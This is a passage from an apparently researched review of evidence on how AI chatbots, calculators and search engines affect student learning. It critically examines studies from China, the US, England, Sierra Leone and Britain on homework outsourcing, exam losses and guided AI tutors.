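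Liu, Christian and colleagues noticed the flaw and ran a second experiment, in which everyone first solved three easy problems alone so that the researchers could use the results to decide whom to exclude. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a loss of 0.2 SD that the researchers could be fairly confident wasn't chance. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could have been chance. The researchers report the same pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

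In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Copying may not explain the gap, even though the people who asked for answers had done about as well as everyone else on the easy opening problems. People who had the AI sidebar but said they ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Since they didn't use the AI, they must have been more able or motivated from the start, in a way the easy problems didn't measure. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or motivated.

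The control group had also just practised eleven problems unaided, so part of their advantage came from practice that the AI group had skipped. Participants earned about three dollars whether or not they solved the problems, so they had less reason to persist than a student preparing for an algebra exam. The experiments are better evidence of a small immediate loss of skill than of a lasting loss of persistence.

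### After months of homework

To study longer periods, researchers rely on the records of students who started using chatbots on their own. The fullest records come from the county in central China that Strömberg and colleagues studied, where the nine schools in the sample teach about 90% of secondary students. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of exam marks up to June 2025, and a homework platform recorded when each student opened and submitted each assignment. A survey in June 2025 asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

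The researchers used a form of difference-in-differences that makes a separate comparison for each starting month. For students who began using AI in March 2024, for example, they measured how far marks had moved since February 2024 and subtracted the change over the same months among students who never took up AI. They then averaged the results across all starting months.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and the time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in the monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. (The percentages are shares of the average mark among students not yet using AI.) Losses in the entrance exams for senior high school and college built up more slowly, reaching 24% and 18% respectively among students who had used AI for two years or more. The slower loss makes sense because these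 exams cover several years' work, and a student who began outsourcing work to AI in spring 2025 would have missed only that spring's material.

Because Strömberg and colleagues did not see what students typed into their chatbots, they inferred outsourcing from how long assignments took. Students without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, so the researchers counted any AI user who did as outsourcing. By this measure, 58% of AI users outsourced their work, as did 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. Half of this longer-term group finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. The measure would also include students who worked faster because an AI explained the material well. But those students should do well in exams, and the students who finished quickly did very badly.

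The remaining users, who kept up with non-users in exams, spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework. They got higher homework marks than non-users who took equally long, so they were probably using AI on the homework. The researchers read this as evidence that AI reduced the hours students worked but not what they learned per hour. They also warn that the link with homework time doesn't prove cause, since parents who watch their children work, for example, could explain both the longer hours and the better marks.

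These students spend 42 to 44 hours a week on learning, and outsourcing saved them between 2.2 and 2.8 of those hours. It is hard to see how losing about 6% of study time could lower exam marks by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework is an unusually effective kind of study because it makes students recall and apply what they have heard. They add that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource smaller weekday tasks too, and then follow less in class. Both explanations are plausible, but the records can't confirm them.

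Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The effect is this large partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad subjects partly cancel out, so averages vary less than marks in a single subject, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect. In mathematics alone the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still very large and would take the middle student to the 20th percentile. By the OECD's rule of thumb, in which 0.2 SD is about a year of schooling, students would have lost about four years of schooling in six months. The comparison is loose, because the rule comes from a broad international test and the monthly exams cover recent lessons, but it shows why the estimate is hard to believe.

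The most serious remaining reason for caution is that students may have given the wrong dates for when they registered with each AI tool. Teachers asked them to look the dates up, but nobody could check that they did, and some were recalling events from nearly three years before. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the dates had been too late, students' marks would have begun to fall before them, which didn't happen. Dates that were too early would make the loss appear to start slowly but wouldn't change its final size.

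Some students said they had started using AI in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. A few AI text generators already existed, and the researchers mention that some students reached foreign tools through VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from. But few twelve- or fifteen-year-olds in a Chinese county could have had an AI doing their homework in October 2022. They may have misremembered, or counted something else, such as an app that searches for answers. This matters because the largest estimated losses come from these students, whose AI use is the hardest to believe. The estimated loss after five months of use was around 25% in early 2023, when they were the earliest starters, and declined to 16% by June 2025.

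A second doubt is whether students who had never used AI are a fair comparison. By mid-2025 they were only a fifth of all students, and they may have had unusual parents or convictions. The two groups did have similar earlier marks and family incomes, and their exam results moved together until the users started using AI. The researchers also repeated the analysis after adding students who had not started yet to the comparison group, and the estimated loss was 20.05% both times, with the same margin of error. It is odd for such different comparison groups to give such similar results, and anyone who reproduces the analysis should check that the second calculation really used different students.

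Illness or a loss of interest in school might also lead a student both to start using AI and to stop studying. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall this far without AI. Among 212,370 observations that AI had not affected, they found only four in which a student's average later dropped by 12% or more, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Marks this steady are remarkable for teenagers, even when averaged across subjects and months. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that teachers had changed their own exams, because marks fell by a similar 23% in county-wide exams, where every school used the same exam.

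The headline entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24% apply only to students who said they had started using AI by June 2023, and few students were using it that year. Averaged over all AI users, a much larger group, the loss was 5% to 7%, or about 0.3 to 0.5 SD. Because each student takes these exams only once or twice, the researchers couldn't check whether users and non-users had been progressing similarly before the users started using AI.

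### In supervised placement tests

Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who used AI either, so they compared word problems with graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. They first looked at time spent, using 3.2 million records of students learning mathematics on the ALEKS platform between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. The researchers detected no fall among ten-year-olds.

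To check whether students had become quicker at word problems, or the company had rewritten them, the researchers used data from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student takes first. Some students sit the test at home and others sit it under supervision in a test centre. Across 12 million answers, the time spent on word problems at home fell by 12% relative to graph problems, but it didn't change in the supervised tests. If students had become faster, they would have been faster in the test centre too.

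This is strong evidence that students were getting outside help. The researchers have far less data on whether students learned less. Colleges let students practise on ALEKS and then retake the placement test. The software normally chooses each question according to how the student is doing, so the researchers looked only at the one question in thirty that it assigns regardless of the student's earlier answers. The 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is therefore based on only 66 questions.

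A 25% cut in the odds of a correct answer is easy to misread. If 80% of students get a question right, the odds are 4 to 1. Cutting them by 25% makes them 3 to 1, so 75% of students get it right, a loss of 5 points. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, by the education reporter Jill Barshay, instead describes a fall from about 80% to about 60% correct as a cut of roughly 25% in the odds. At 60% the odds would be 1.5 to 1, a cut of more than 60%. The 60% figure probably came from taking a quarter off the percentage itself. Even the most pessimistic end of the researchers' confidence interval, a 44% cut in the odds, would lower the share of correct answers from 80% to 69%.

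The evidence for this result is also borderline because there were so few answers. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "word problem" and "graph problem" labels a thousand times, between 3% and 6% of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, depending on how they shuffled. When they assumed a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, they estimated an 18% cut in the odds.

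Rismanchian and colleagues put most weight on the contrast with unsupervised tests, where students did better on word problems after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that only AI explains a fall in one setting and a rise in the other. But a decline in students' reading since 2022, combined with AI use at home, would produce the same pattern. Students would do worse on word problems in the test centre, because word problems are mostly reading, and at home a chatbot would hide the decline. The rise at home is good evidence that students use AI during tests there, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in the test centre.

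If AI caused the 5-point loss, that figure is an average over everyone who took the supervised test, including students who did all their own practice. If one student in three had AI do their practice, those students would have lost about 15 points each. Nobody can check this with the ALEKS data, because they don't link students' practice to their placement tests.

### When the university supplies the AI

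The University of Maryland wanted evidence before giving its AI assistant to all 40,000 students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu for a study. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials that the professor selected. Liu compared professors who taught the same course or similar ones.

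*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 students. In courses that some professors taught with the AI tutor and others taught without it, students with the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 SD, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The summary of another version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure. Students with the tutor also participated less on the course website, by 0.90 SD on a measure that includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for the others.

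In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever opened it, and around 40% of those used it in just one session. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the results "lack face validity", and the arithmetic supports this. If the assistant affected only the students who opened it, an average loss of 0.29 SD over the whole group means a loss of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, per user. That would move an average student to the 3rd percentile, in many cases after one session.

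The assistant could have harmed students who never opened it if its presence changed how professors taught. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that users reported asking their instructors fewer questions, but that finding is also about users. A simpler possibility is that the two groups of professors differed by chance. There were 2,379 students, but only 30 professors were randomly assigned, and professors set and mark their own coursework. Some mark harshly. Some assign a quiz every week and others assign none, which would greatly affect the website measure.

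Suppose 15% of the variation in grades comes from differences between professors, each with about 80 students. With grades measured in SDs, the variance of the average grade in a group of 15 professors is then (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 80) ÷ 15, or about 0.011. Doubling that for two groups and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.15, and so a 95% margin of about ±0.29 SD. Matching professors by course should narrow the margin somewhat, but chance could still produce a difference of about 0.29 SD between two groups of 15.

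The trial also tested the addition of one more chatbot rather than AI against no AI, because students in the other 15 professors' courses could use ChatGPT whenever they liked. About 74% of requests to the new chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for a test, and fewer than 1% were for comments on the student's own work. Professors could switch the chatbot to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it switched on at the end of term.

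Other evidence from universities is more reassuring. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university teacher who writes online as rojasc describes letting one section of a course use AI for a semester while barring it in another, which was given study strategies that didn't involve AI. The students with AI felt more efficient and confident but did no better in supervised exams. They apparently did no worse either, although the two sections may have differed in other ways. Fischer and colleagues studied 334 students preparing for an exam and found that those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook. These students stood to gain from a good result, so they had reason to use the tutor to learn.

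### Who loses most

The studies measure different things, but most of their estimates are fairly close when expressed as a share of what students would otherwise have scored. Students who had AI do their practice lost around 15% to 20%. They include the Turkish students with the open assistant and the people who asked for answers in the second fractions experiment, who scored 65%, about a sixth below the control group's 77%. The average loss is nearer 5% to 10% when it includes people who had AI but used it in other ways. It was 8% for the whole AI group in the fractions experiment, about 6% for students on the supervised placement test, and 5% to 7% for AI users in the Chinese entrance exams. Some of this agreement is luck, since a fractions test after fifteen minutes has little in common with a college entrance exam after years of study. The 20% fall in China's monthly exams fits the higher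 range, since about four in five of those users seem to have been having AI do their work. Measured in standard deviations, it looks far larger than the other losses, partly because students' averages vary so little. Doubts about that study's dates and comparison group are still reason enough not to base school policy on it.

The Chinese data are still the best source on which students lose most, because errors that affect all students equally would not change the differences between groups. The figures below are falls in monthly exam marks six to ten months after students started using AI.

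| Compared by | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of AI use a week | Five or more: 30% | Under one: 5% |
| Subject | Social sciences: 27% | Chinese: 9% |
| Stage of school | Lower secondary: 24% | Upper secondary: 17% |
| Earlier marks | Top third: 24% | Bottom third: 16% |
| Sex | Boys: 22% | Girls: 18% |

The hours matter most, and they account for nearly all of the difference between boys and girls. The gap between strong and weak students is partly due to the units. Every fall in the table is a share of the *average* mark, and stronger students had more marks to lose, so as a share of their own marks the two groups are closer together than 24% and 16%. Even so, these figures don't support the common assumption that able students are safe. Stronger students also started using AI two or three months earlier than the weakest.

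The evidence on age is mixed. In China the younger students lost more, while on ALEKS the ten-year-olds hadn't changed their habits at all and the middle-school students had changed only a little. Supervision may explain both. American ten-year-olds do much of their work with an adult nearby, and few have a chatbot of their own. In the Chinese county, teachers told the researchers that the older students were the ones whose time was full of supervised work. If so, the risk comes from working alone with a chatbot, and age matters mainly because it determines how much time a student spends doing that. The usual argument for protecting the youngest, that they are still learning the foundations, could also be true, but none of these studies measures what happens to a child who outsources learning to read or add.

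It is also unclear whether students recover. The estimated loss in the Chinese data fell from about 25% to 16% over two and a half years, perhaps because students and teachers were learning to cope, but the early figures depend on the least believable starting dates. The experiments were too short to show whether the losses last.

### A trial that would settle it

Researchers can't run a year-long trial that gives chatbots to some students and keeps them from others, because the second group already has chatbots on their phones. But researchers can control where students practice, and that could be enough to measure how much they lose.

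They could assign classes at random to three groups. One group would take its homework home as usual. Another would do the same homework at school, in a supervised room, without AI. The third would do it under the same supervision with an ordinary chatbot open. Comparing the two supervised groups would show what AI does when the time spent on homework stays the same, the condition under which Strömberg and colleagues found almost no loss. Comparing the home group with the supervised group that had no AI would show how much students lose under present arrangements. That figure would include any loss from copying from friends and websites, which students did before AI existed, so the researchers would also need schools' results from before 2022 to judge how much of the loss is new.

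The final test should be an external exam that outside examiners mark, so that lenient marking by teachers can't affect the result, and the students should sit another one a year later. The homework platform should record time, as the Chinese one did. Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish which comparison is the main one.

If 15% of the variation in exam marks lies between classes and each class has 25 students, an experiment with three groups would need roughly 72 classes per group, or 216 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. That is about the effect the better fractions experiment found. Adjusting for each student's earlier marks could halve the number of classes needed. A large city could supply enough classes from a single school year. New York and Los Angeles, which have both just restricted AI in their schools, could have learned a good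 deal by introducing their rules in randomly chosen schools first.

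## What calculators and search engines did to learning

Students who let AI do their practice tend to do worse when they later work alone. How much that matters depends on how often they will have to work alone. Few adults can find a square root with pencil and paper, and hardly anyone minds because every phone can do it. Perhaps in twenty years people will feel the same way about solving equations like 3(x − 4) = 18.

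A person may have reason to keep a skill even when a tool is always available, because other skills may depend on it. A student who has to look up 3 × 4 will find it hard to see why 3(x − 4) isn't 3x − 4, and a shopkeeper with no feel for numbers won't notice when a misplaced decimal point makes a bill ten times too big. The work may also be worth doing for its own sake. Writing an essay on *Macbeth* makes a student think about the play, even if nobody needs the essay.

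Experiments can show whether relying on a machine for one skill damages others, though not whether thinking about *Macbeth* is worthwhile. There are about fifty years of evidence on calculators and about twenty-five on search engines.

### Calculators in class

Pocket calculators became cheap enough for schools in the 1970s. Some teachers feared that calculators would make written arithmetic obsolete and leave children unable to count when the batteries died (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., *The calculator analogy*, 2026). Others hoped that pupils would spend less time on tedious sums and more on problems and ideas. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association of mathematics teachers, shared this hope and recommended that schools use calculators.

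In a typical early study, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others didn't, and all pupils took a test before and after. Roberts reviewed 34 such studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980). The calculator classes were better at computation, especially when they could also use calculators in the test, but there was little sign that they understood concepts better. To find out whether calculators had weakened pupils' own arithmetic, researchers had to test them without calculators.

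In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in a meta-analysis, which expresses each study's result in standard deviations and averages them. They found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that the average pupil's skills improved slightly. The exception was fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, where average pupils who used calculators for a sustained period fell behind in basic skills. Fourth-graders are usually still learning long multiplication and division, so the calculator may have done the steps they were supposed to be practising. That explanation is a guess, and the result could also be due to chance, since it comes from one grade among many.

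Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that the effect of calculators depended on whether pupils could also use them in the test. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and the test improved at calculation and problem solving. Results were mixed when pupils had them only in lessons, but their skills did not suffer. Pupils who used calculators also liked mathematics more than those who did not.

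Voinea and colleagues reviewed four meta-analyses of calculators and other classroom computing, and found largely positive effects of small to moderate size. Gains were largest in lessons that teachers or researchers had designed around the calculator, and smaller where pupils used it only for drills or to check results. The review found no global erosion of skills, but this does not rule out losses in a particular grade.

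These averages come from classrooms where children were still learning to do sums by hand. Hembree and Dessart's conclusion applies to calculators used "in concert with" traditional instruction, so it is poor evidence about children who never learn long division.

### England takes calculators out of the test

England's national curriculum used to suggest introducing calculators at seven. In 2012 Elizabeth Truss, then the minister for education and childcare, announced that 11-year-olds would sit their national mathematics tests without calculators from 2014. She argued that children who relied on them were missing a rigorous grounding in mental and written arithmetic, according to BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests*. The government's evidence included an international survey in which 98% of England's ten-year-olds were allowed calculators in mathematics lessons,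 among the highest rates in the world (announcement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds*, 2012). But the 98% measures permission, so it would include classes that rarely used calculators.

The National Union of Teachers called the calculator ban "a retrograde step", and several academics objected to its effect on the test. One of the three papers had allowed calculators. In one of its questions, given in Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*, tickets for a school play cost £2.75 each, Dev sells 23, and the pupil has to find how much money he collects. With a calculator, the question tests whether an 11-year-old knows to multiply 23 by 2.75, but without one, a child who knows this can still lose the mark through a mistake in the long multiplication. In the University of Oxford's *Banning calculators in primary schools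 a ‘backward step’, academics warn* (2014), Terezinha Nunes, a professor of educational studies at Oxford, said that dropping the calculator paper would mean more testing of calculation and less of mathematical reasoning.

Simple problems can test the same reasoning without a calculator if they use round numbers, such as 20 tickets at £3. This works less well for problems with realistic data, where the numbers are rarely round. The government seems to have accepted a similar argument for the strongest pupils, since the Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2, level 6, 2014 mathematics tests* (2014) still included a paper with calculators. Its policy was to keep calculators from children until they were fluent without them.

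Hembree and Dessart's fourth-grade result gives that policy some support, though more for limiting calculators in lessons than for removing them from a test. Richardson, in *Calculators 'a plus' for young mathematicians after all*, describes a newer review for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds and summarises research for English schools. But that review concluded that calculators help young pupils with arithmetic, and with problem solving when teachers use them well. England's own experience can't settle the matter because there is no comparison group. The government changed the test for every school at once and brought in a new curriculum the same year.

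### Remembering where to look

A search engine takes over remembering, as a calculator takes over computing. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published a much-cited set of four experiments on what this does to memory. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some believed the computer would save what they typed, and others believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more. In another, the computer put each statement in a named folder, and people recalled the folder better than the statement. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that people treat the internet as they might treat a knowledgeable friend, remembering where to find information instead of the information itself.

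The best-known attempt to repeat this work failed, but it repeated a different experiment from the same paper. In that experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words. After hard questions they were slower on words such as "Google", supposedly because the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues reran it in 2018 and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together.

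Sparrow objected that many of the words had become obsolete since she ran the original in 2006, and that the new version had changed a number-memorising task that participants did at the same time. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, researchers in Berlin repeated the experiment with up-to-date German words, including Spotify and WhatsApp, and restored the number task. The results from 89 people were five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

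Neither team repeated the memory experiments. Psychologists who did repeat the saving experiment got the original result, but only when a practice round had shown people that the computer saved reliably. That makes sense, since people have little reason to rely on a computer that may lose their files. In other experiments, people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, presumably because they could stop thinking about the first.

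*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combines 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and reports a moderate effect overall. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes memory tests with brain measurements and studies of how clever people feel when they have the internet. The individual effects run from −0.85 SD to 4.38 SD, which is far too wide a range for a single phenomenon. Gong and Yang also write that people who know more to begin with are less affected, which would matter for schools, but region of the world was the only characteristic that significantly explained differences between the studies.

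All this is reasonable evidence that people make less effort to remember what they expect to find again. Forgetting an isolated fact, such as the size of an ostrich's eye, matters little because anyone can look it up in seconds. It matters more when the fact is needed to understand something else, because a student reading about the causes of a war can't stop to search for every name and date.

Searching for information doesn't necessarily help people remember it. In a 2021 study that The Hechinger Report describes, people who searched for information online learned less than people who were given the same material to read on a screen. More effort doesn't always mean more learning. Typing queries and choosing between links takes effort, but little of it involves thinking about the subject. People who want an AI to give and explain answers could fairly cite this result.

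### Searching and asking a chatbot

Most students already used search engines for homework when chatbots arrived, so several researchers have compared the two directly. The largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 participants, favours search. In these experiments, reported by Melumad and Yun in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, participants read about an everyday subject, such as how to grow vegetables, using either a chatbot or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Chatbot users wrote shorter, more generic advice and felt they had learned less. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that the difference persisted when both groups saw the same facts, and when both used Google but one group read its AI summary while the other followed links. So the form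 of the information mattered, apart from its content. But short advice might also reflect boredom, and writing to an imaginary friend is quite different from taking an exam.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected the same result but didn't find it. They asked 194 adults to research a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after the research. The groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they explained their own opinions. With about 97 people per group, an effect as small as 0.2 SD could easily go undetected. The topics were also familiar, and most adults already know the main arguments, so participants had little to learn from either tool.

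Two smaller experiments are even less conclusive. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who had learned with ChatGPT scored lower on a knowledge test than people who had used Google, with a p-value of 0.069. That p-value appears to be one-sided, meaning it covers only differences in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided p-value would be roughly double, so this is weak evidence.

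*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) reports on 123 undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or none of these, then took one quiz immediately and another three weeks later. On simple recall, the ChatGPT group did better than the textbook group at first, but three weeks later it averaged 65.5, against 67.8 for Google and 67.6 for the textbook. On the two harder tasks, ChatGPT and Google were within two points of each other. With only about 31 students in each group, any gap smaller than roughly 11 points could plausibly be due to chance.

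The trial closest to ordinary coursework is by Jiani Li, Yidong Liu and Yong Ye, who randomised 583 students across 12 analytics courses. Students practised with either ChatGPT or a search engine and later took an exam on paper. ChatGPT helped more during practice, but the students who used it scored 4.18 points lower on the exam than those who used search. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern with an open assistant, although here the comparison group also had a powerful tool.

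*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI clearly improved learning. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. On unassisted tests, the AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move the median student to about the 61st percentile, and it kept the advantage a week later. The essays this group wrote with AI were little better than the other group's, but those it wrote a week later, when everyone worked unaided, were better in style and relevance. Students who had used AI to explain concepts improved most.

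The supervised students had a set period to spend on the topic, so AI could not shorten their studying much, and their task was to learn something new from reading. Li, Liu and Ye's students were practising problems, where a chatbot can do the work that students learn from. This may explain the different results, and it fits the Chinese county's records, in which AI users who still spent the time on homework lost little. But no single experiment has varied both the task and the tool, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

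Students can combine AI with web search. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, told 96 vocational students to verify what they found and gave each of them AI, web search or both. Students with both checked sources most and did best on a follow-up task. All the students still had their tools during that task, so the scores don't show how well they would do without them.

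### Homework before ChatGPT

Students could use the web to avoid doing homework long before chatbots existed. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang studied 2,433 students in 12 college lecture courses over eleven years. They compared each student's scores on online homework questions with the same student's scores on exam questions about the same facts or principles. Some students did very well on the homework but worse on the exam, which suggests that the homework had taught them little. The share of students who did not benefit from answering homework questions correctly rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017.

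In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang asked students how they did their homework. Students who worked out their own answers benefited from it, while those who copied answers did not. The obvious explanation for the long rise is that copying became easier as more answers appeared online and more students had phones, but Glass and Kang can't confirm this for the earlier years because they hadn't yet asked students how they did their homework.

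The study's data end five years before ChatGPT came out. If homework had already stopped working for half the students in some courses, it would be wrong to blame AI for all the copying that teachers now see. Learning and the Brain's *How to make sure homework really helps*, an article for teachers, concludes from the study that teachers should use class time to have students try to remember things, because they can't make students do this at home.

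Students could copy an answer from the web only if someone had posted it, so a teacher could prevent this kind of copying by writing new questions. An open assistant can answer new questions too, and it can produce a different answer for every student in the class.

### How far the calculator comparison goes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and that AI is a more extreme version of the same change. Voinea and colleagues think the comparison is useful but breaks down, because a calculator does only the middle part of a problem, and the pupil still has to frame the problem and interpret the result.

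| Step | With a calculator | With an open assistant |
|---|---|---|
| See that the problem is 23 × 2.75 | Pupil | Assistant |
| Work out 63.25 | Calculator | Assistant |
| Read it as £63.25 and judge whether that is sensible | Pupil | Assistant |
| Explain the method | Pupil | Assistant |

A pupil with an AI assistant only has to photograph the question. A search engine falls somewhere between a calculator and the assistant. It doesn't help a pupil who can't say what kind of problem they are facing, unless the exact question is online.

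The most reassuring finding about calculators, that they do no harm on average, does not carry over to open assistants, because it depended on conditions that a chatbot at home removes. Pupils in those studies still had to decide which calculation to do, used the calculator in class with a teacher present, and were also learning the written methods. The calculator research would apply fairly well to an assistant that only did the arithmetic a pupil gave it, such as multiplying 23 by 2.75.

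The lesson about tests does apply to AI, because it concerns measurement and would be true of any tool. Pupils who used calculators gained most when they could also use them in the test, and trials of AI will look similarly good whenever students can use the AI while they are being tested. A school first has to decide whether it wants to know what students can do alone or with help. For arithmetic, employers may care more about what people can do with help, and it would be odd to test an accountant without a spreadsheet.

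Calculators worked best in lessons designed around them, and that finding probably carries over to AI tutors too. Voinea and colleagues cite four meta-analyses from 2025 in which language models had moderate to large positive effects on achievement, with better results when students questioned and revised what the model gave them. The size of those effects is doubtful because most of the trials lasted only weeks and didn't test students again later. Students also do most of their outsourcing to AI outside lessons, where lesson plans don't apply.

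Altman's point about changing the test is harder to judge. Schools could move on from calculation because students still had the more demanding work of setting up the problem. An AI can do that too, as well as the harder problem after it. Schools can still ask students to do this work unaided, but they will need a reason other than that machines can't do it.

One test of whether schools can drop a skill is whether later learning depends on it. Schools gave up logarithm tables and slide rules without much loss because these were only ways of getting a number, and pupils didn't need them for anything they learned afterwards. But pupils do need to recognise that a word problem about tickets calls for multiplication, because algebra, physics and economics require the same kind of recognition. Using an AI also requires it when nobody has already written the question down. A student can photograph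 a worksheet, but an adult choosing between two mortgages has to work out what to ask.

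## Trials of tutors that guide and tutors that answer

A tutor that guides ought to teach more than an open assistant, because it leaves students the part of a problem they most need to practise. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, the guided version of GPT-4 only prevented a loss. Students who used it did no better in the exam than students with a textbook.

The measured benefit of a guided tutor depends on what it is compared with. Suppose students average 60 marks after practising with a textbook, 50 with an open assistant such as ChatGPT, and 60 with a guided tutor. The guided tutor would raise marks by ten at a school whose students would otherwise use ChatGPT, but would not raise them at a school that could have kept its students on the textbook. Most trials compare a guided tutor only with ordinary study or teaching. A few compare it with a human tutor, and fewer still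 with an AI that answers.

### Against ordinary study and teaching

The largest gain comes from a physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 194 students who took two lessons in consecutive weeks. Half took the first lesson in class, solving problems in groups with instructors on hand, and the other half took it at home with a GPT-4 tutor. The groups swapped for the second lesson. Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The typical gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, an effect of between 0.73 and 1.3 SD. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

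*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, cites a review of 747 randomised trials in education with a median effect of 0.10 SD. The Harvard result is extraordinary by comparison, though a narrow test straight after the lesson probably enlarged it. The course's instructors had also prepared the tutor, giving it full solutions and telling it to reveal one step at a time. That may have mattered a great deal, but no group had a tutor that answered freely, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from revealing solutions gradually.

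Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, classes were chosen at random to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students through a problem with questions. Google asked the teachers of those classes to use it in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests.

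The classes with Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Google equates the estimate with 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. These classes averaged fifteen hours with the chatbot, which can hardly replace more than a year of school. The converted figure is so large mostly because pupils in those countries learn little in a typical year.

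The tutor, Gemini, asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%, and pupils concentrated on getting answers in only 5% of conversations. The teacher introduced the lesson, pairs of pupils shared a device, and the class then discussed what they had found. Teachers of the control classes had the same training but taught as usual, so the 0.258 SD is the combined effect of the devices, pair work, prepared questions and tutor. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' part essential.

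Stronger pupils gained more. The gain rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD a pupil started above the average, so a pupil who started one SD above average would have gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one SD below only about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that motivation and weak reading limited the weaker pupils' gains, which is plausible for a tutor that works entirely through text. Some pupils also dropped out of the results, as the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

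Dropout was worse in a British trial of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, among pupils preparing for their GCSE science exams, which are taken at about 16. According to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), 929 pupils took the first test and 644 the last. Pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks and those who revised as usual 11.39, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. But a third of the control group never took the final test, compared with 28% of the Medly group. If the pupils who left were the least keen, the control group was left with a larger share of keen pupils, and the result understates the gain. If they left for other reasons, the result may overstate it.

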